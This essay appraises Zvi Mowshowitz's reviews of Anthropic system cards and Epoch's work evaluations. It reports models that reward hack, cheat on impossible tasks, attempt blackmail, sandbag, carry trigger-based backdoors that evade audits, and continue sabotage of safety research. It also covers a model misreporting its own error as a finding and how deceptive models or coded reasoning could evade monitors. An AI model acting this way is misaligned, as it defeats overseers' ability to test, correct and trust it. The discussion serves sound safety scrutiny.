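In November 2026, Mowshowitz advised saving Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks and using Claude Opus 5.5 for most others. Anthropic recommended much the same. Its guidance also covered cheaper models for simple work and different effort levels, which he thought sensible for anyone running jobs at scale. For everyone else, he thought not having to think about the choice was more important.

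Mowshowitz's case for Fable on hard tasks relies on the official benchmarks. Some showed almost no gain over Opus 5.5, and Opus stayed ahead on two. He noted that on those two, a judge rates the finished work and the scoring is not fully objective. He singled out Fable's gain on the Remote Labor Index, which he said "alone establishes" that the model can do important things that were previously impossible. That index also depends on judges, though they are human. Fable 5 had fallen short of the professional on 84% of projects, so a large gain could still leave most projects below that standard.

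The next day Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the project, defines a score as the share of items a model satisfies on the checklist for a human employee's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, but all of that work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

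Mowshowitz and Epoch agree that Fable 5.2 is among the strongest models available. He reserves it for the hardest tasks, and it is one of the two models that lead Epoch's index. Only Epoch could measure how far Fable still falls short of a competent employee, because it gave every model the same jobs and judged them by a standard set by people who do those jobs. Readers can learn from Mowshowitz's post which model to pick, and from Epoch's results that someone still has to check the model's work and that errors like the one involving the token budget can be hard to spot.

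Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, its headline finding that no model meets the standard is partly a result of how it chooses tasks. The tasks also reflect one research group's work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they found it bad at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive", which is close to Mowshowitz's own reason for keeping it in reserve.

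## What the posts catch and what they miss

### Whether a deceptive model would leave traces

A model that was hiding its aims would try to behave well in its developer's tests, so good results in a system card are weaker evidence than they look. One critic of the Claude 4 card asked, for every experiment in it, whether Anthropic would have seen anything different if the model were deceptive.

The critic was worried because Anthropic tested many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a company keeps training until a snapshot does well on the tests and then releases that snapshot, the released model is bound to pass. An honest model would pass, but so would one that recognized the tests and played along, or one that had only learned to avoid the behaviours Anthropic was looking for. The critic doubted that Opus 4 was scheming but found little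 in the card to rule it out. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it, but did not test the final model. Opus 4 also did worse than weaker models at hiding sabotage, and when reporting this, Anthropic did not discuss whether the model had underperformed on purpose.

How much a clean card should reassure a reader depends on how often the tests would catch a deceptive model. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model always gets a clean card. If the tests catch 90% of deceptive models, a clean card lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If they catch 50%, it falls to about 2.6%, and if they catch 10%, it falls only to about 4.5%.

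A co-author of the card replied that its alignment assessment was not a safety case, meaning a full argument that deployment is safe. The argument for release was mainly that Opus 4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, while ASL-3 covered misuse. The co-author also disputed that Anthropic had trained the model until it passed the tests, saying that much of the assessment was an open-ended search for bad behaviour and that Anthropic had made little effort to train away some of what it found, including the blackmail. But the co-author agreed with the critic about future models that could hide their abilities.

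The argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm stops working as models improve. By April 2026 Anthropic believed Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every task in its sabotage scenarios, given enough computing power, no monitoring, and repeated attempts. From then on, evidence that the model was not inclined to attempt sabotage mattered much more.

Mowshowitz raised the problem briefly in his first Claude 4 post. He called the lack of observed deception good news unless the model was successfully fooling everyone, but did not pursue the matter because so much else in the card pointed the other way. In the Mythos post, he addressed it more fully. He asked whether Anthropic's process would find a dangerous model and answered, "Up to a point, yes," because a deceptive model would have to fool all the tests at once. Anthropic measures each model under many conditions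 and compares it with earlier ones, so deliberate underperformance in some places should produce inconsistent scores. The model would also have to succeed on its first try, because a single detected attempt could give it away.

In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to misbehave only after a particular trigger, such as opening a memory file that it had already opened several times. Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect the problem. Mowshowitz concluded that a model could evade the audit by behaving well until it had overwhelming evidence that it was not being tested. Such a model would miss many opportunities to misbehave, but it would almost never expose itself by mistake. The experiment supported the prediction that Mowshowitz had promised to edit if it proved wrong, and that prediction is still in the post.

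Mowshowitz is at his best when he asks what a test could not have detected. To check whether Mythos Preview was hiding coded messages in its written reasoning, Anthropic retrained the model on paraphrased reasoning, which should have erased any code, and found no change in performance. Mowshowitz pointed out that this test would reveal only a code that helped the model do mathematics, because a code for evading a monitor would not affect its mathematics scores.

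Mowshowitz changed his assessment of another finding. Because of a technical error, the software that rewarded the model during training had access to its reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. A model rewarded partly on its reasoning can learn to make that reasoning look good, whatever it is actually doing. Mowshowitz at first thought this was basically fatal to the reasoning as evidence. After other people pushed back, he wrote that he had overreacted, though he still thought it was a pretty big deal. He suggested fixing the error, retraining the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and comparing the two versions, so that people could measure much of what they were arguing about.

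Later evidence favours the critic's side. In his September post, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had trained a version of Opus to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. That model still passed the company's automated alignment assessments, and its overall score rose slightly.

### His forecasts

The published record points against Mowshowitz's May 2025 forecast that Anthropic would probably find ASL-3 unnecessary for Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), released in August, puts both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic did not yet have to decide whether ASL-3 was necessary, because its policy required a new full assessment only if a model had improved on risk-relevant tests by the equivalent of four times the computing power, or if six months of other improvements had built up. Opus 4.1 met neither condition.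 In April 2026 Mowshowitz described ASL-3 as the level Anthropic was using, and by September the company had judged its newest model to be past the lower weapons threshold.

So he seems to have been wrong about what Anthropic would do. It remains unclear whether Opus 4 ever needed the protections, but his argument for switching them on still holds because it was based on what Anthropic could not rule out.

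Mowshowitz did better on blackmail. When a researcher said that models from every leading developer would attempt it, he admitted that "we don't have the receipts on that yet" but expected it to be true. In August, Anthropic reported that nearly every model it tested in a simulated blackmail scenario, including many from other developers, attempted blackmail at worryingly high rates, though this does not establish his stronger claim about o3.

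His doubts about Mythos are harder to score. In April 2026 he was confident that Anthropic had the model's alignment about right, though less so than the company, and he said his confidence was falling fast. Anthropic then rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Mowshowitz presumed that the risk from Mythos 5 was "still likely low" but higher than from Mythos Preview, since the new model was more capable and partly open to the public. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low". The company raised its rating to "low" in its August risk report, which Mowshowitz covered in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and kept that rating in the September card.

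Anthropic had thus moved to roughly the word he was using two months earlier. This counts only slightly in his favour, because he gave no probabilities and "low" has no agreed numerical meaning. The incidents Anthropic cited for the change also took place during cybersecurity evaluations, where its staff could see them. They are evidence that models sometimes overstep, as he had been saying for months, but weaker evidence about the hidden misalignment that worried him most.

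### Mistakes, inherited and his own

A reader of a system card can check whether its parts agree with each other but can't rerun the experiments. The Claude 4 card contained an error that only Anthropic could find. Anthropic had given models impossible programming tasks and measured how often they cheated, with and without an instruction not to. In September 2025 it corrected the rates with the instruction from 5% to 19% for Opus 4 and from 10% to 7% for Sonnet 4, which made Opus 4's rate the higher of the two. Opus 4 cheated 51% of the time without the instruction, so the instruction reduced its cheating by a factor of about 2.7, though the caption under the table still lists the reduction as "over 9×".

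Mowshowitz had reprinted the instruction in his May post as a way to reduce cheating. His advice remained sound after the correction, since the instruction does help. But neither he nor his readers could have known that Opus 4 still cheated on almost a fifth of the impossible tasks when given the instruction.

The posts can catch errors that show up as contradictions. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic's summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. In his post, Mowshowitz gives the right rating and mentions that he had clarified the point. The post refers to 22 June as a future date, so unless he added that remark later, he had resolved the discrepancy before Anthropic published its correction.

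A short delay can also help. The Mythos Preview card came out on 7 April 2026. The next day Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to Mythos that had come from Opus 4.6, and revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare. Mowshowitz published on 9 April, so he may well have worked from the corrected text, which a reviewer who published within hours of the release could not have done.

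Mowshowitz's own errors are mostly slips of wording, but some change the meaning. For the Mythos card, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees on whether the model could replace an L4, a relatively junior engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic concluded that the results were consistent with Mythos *not* being a replacement. Mowshowitz rightly objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out Mythos being one. But he wrote the question as whether they were "inconsistent with it not being a drop-in L4", which is Anthropic's question in negative form. A reader pointed out the mistake on LessWrong, a forum that carries copies of his posts, but it is still in the Substack version.

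Other errors are easier to miss. In the Claude 4 post, Mowshowitz described the model as about 98% accurate on harmless requests, but the figure came from tests with harmful ones. He also uses "false positive" to mean a harmless request that the model refuses in the Claude 4 post, but a harmful request that it grants in the Mythos post. Someone comparing the two posts on refusals could easily conclude the opposite of what he meant.

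### Fable 5's hidden limits

If public reading of system cards makes developers behave better, Fable 5 is the clearest example, though the credit isn't Mowshowitz's. Anthropic had disclosed in the card that it would secretly limit the model's help with building rival frontier models. When a request triggered this safeguard, Anthropic would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and the user would see no refusal or switch to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

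Other readers found the passage first. On 10 June the programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, crediting Jonathon Ready with highlighting it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* defended Anthropic's right to use visible filters, however frustrating, and singled out the hidden limits as the damaging part. Anthropic dropped the policy within 48 hours of announcing it. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

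Mowshowitz's post, published after the reversal, explains why a safeguard that affected so few people caused so much anger. Visible safeguards show attackers what triggers them, so a developer has to make them broader. Hidden ones can be narrower, which is why Anthropic chose them. But users who know that hidden limits exist may suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd. Mowshowitz argued that worry about 3% of queries would do much more harm than visibly switching models on 0.3%, even though the visible safeguard would trigger ten times as often as the hidden one. His percentages are invented, but the argument holds as long as worried users greatly outnumber affected ones, which seems likely.

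Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ and Anthropic's explanation a B−. He was much harsher on the people who stayed angry, calling some of them "puritanical, fanatical, loud and obnoxious". Yet by his own account, a massive negative reaction had caused the change he was praising, and a calm review of the same passage a few days later might not have done so.

His own requests have a weaker record. The August 2025 addendum included another table of false refusals, but Anthropic again left out the line he had requested for the ASL-3 safeguards. In April 2026, after Anthropic had held back Mythos because of the risk of cyberattacks, he complained that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not treat cyberattack as a major category. He was still complaining in September. By then Anthropic was publishing figures on how often its cyber classifiers fired, but paying customers had been demanding fewer false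 alarms since June, which is enough to explain why it did so.

Anthropic's staff do read outside criticism. Mowshowitz's Mythos post reproduces an exchange between Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the card made the model sound too well aligned, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who helped write the card. Thomas said his early drafts had been blunter and asked for examples of other misleading passages. Readers learn a little about how the card's wording developed, which they could not learn from the card itself. But Thomas was answering Soares, so the exchange is not evidence that Mowshowitz's own posts have changed a card.

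### Independence

Mowshowitz clearly prefers Anthropic to most other developers. In the Mythos post he wrote that Anthropic's style of alignment had a substantial chance of being meaningful, though it was vastly insufficient in its current form. He gave the approach of OpenAI and most other laboratories very little chance, except as a stepping stone. He also said outright that he was taking Anthropic's word for Mythos's hacking abilities. His reasons were that Anthropic had demonstrated numerous bugs in public, the biggest technology and security firms were cooperating, and a false claim would quickly have backfired. These are good reasons to believe the abilities were real, but they are less useful for judging how well Anthropic had handled the risk, and he needed to keep those two questions separate.

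Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for refusing the power that the software flaws could have given it, and said such refusals are rare. A reader replied that they happen every day, since almost every company refrains from hacking its competitors, if only for legal and reputational reasons. The reader had a point, because Mowshowitz was giving Anthropic moral credit for something most people would expect of a company.

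Besides the disputes over automated research and the loosened security rules, Mowshowitz has repeatedly and plainly rejected Anthropic's judgments about how dangerous its models are. The Mythos 5 card described a biology exercise in which two of three teams of generalists, working with the model, beat all three teams of specialists. In 16 hours, the teams did work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. Anthropic held that the model fell short of CB-2, the higher weapons threshold. Mowshowitz thought it had probably crossed "the real CB-2", meaning the danger the threshold was supposed to detect.

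In September Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was getting close to its second tier of cyber capability, at which a model can run whole operations and develop new attacks without human help. Mowshowitz replied, "I don't believe Anthropic," and said the model had probably reached that tier already. He objected in a similar way on influence campaigns. Anthropic had declined to say that the model had conclusively reached the higher tier, because nobody had tested its effect on real people. Mowshowitz argued that a developer that skips the decisive test should assume the model would have passed it.

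These disagreements have little consequence for Anthropic because they are mostly about labels. The company was already applying the cyber safeguards that the higher tier would have required, and Mowshowitz accepted that this made the argument moot in practice. He described the general approach as "mitigation by vibes" and thought that Anthropic had so far "vibed wisely". In September he added that this is fine only if those involved are trustworthy, and that he would not expect second-tier laboratories, except perhaps Google, to act as responsibly. His verdict on a release therefore depends partly on his opinion of the company, and readers who don't share that opinion will get more from his individual objections.

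### Specialists and evaluators with inside access

People who spend longer on one question often answer it better. In his Claude 4 post, Mowshowitz guessed that the ASL-3 safeguards added about 1% to computing costs. A reader checked the research paper on the classifiers, which reported that they added 20% to the cost of running an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Opus 4 was five times as expensive to use, so classifiers of the same size would add about 20% ÷ 5 = 4%, and plausibly as much as 10%. That estimate assumes that prices reflect costs, but unlike Mowshowitz's guess, it has a source and a method. The critic who asked about deception also went deeper into that question than Mowshowitz did in his Claude 4 post, where he had more than a hundred other pages to cover.

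Some evidence requires access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute took a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single forbidden cyber request and two days to extend this to longer tasks. It also found that when sabotage of safety research was already under way, Mythos 5 continued it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz could report these results and ask what caused them, but he could not have produced them.

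Evaluators inside a company can see still more, including the evidence behind its claims, but they are slower and need its permission to publish. Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, a pilot for the kind of argument it expected to need for later models. It published METR's review with the report but redacted some of the text. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes the report as about 60 pages on why the risk was very low, and explains that Anthropic avoided the term "safety case" because the field does not yet have the rigour that the term implies elsewhere. Anthropic finalized the report on 26 October 2025, five months after it released the model, whereas Mowshowitz's first review took three days.

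The same trade-off applied to METR's investigation at Anthropic a year later, when the company redacted much of the best evidence. Mowshowitz had none of that evidence, but he could say publicly within days that he thought the company was wrong.

His posts are most useful on technical questions when they bring such work together. In September he concluded that jailbreaks were no reason to hold back Fable 5.1. He based that judgment on 74 hours of attacks by one outside firm, 6,700 prompts from another and an automated attacker run by a third, all of which he learned about from Anthropic's card.
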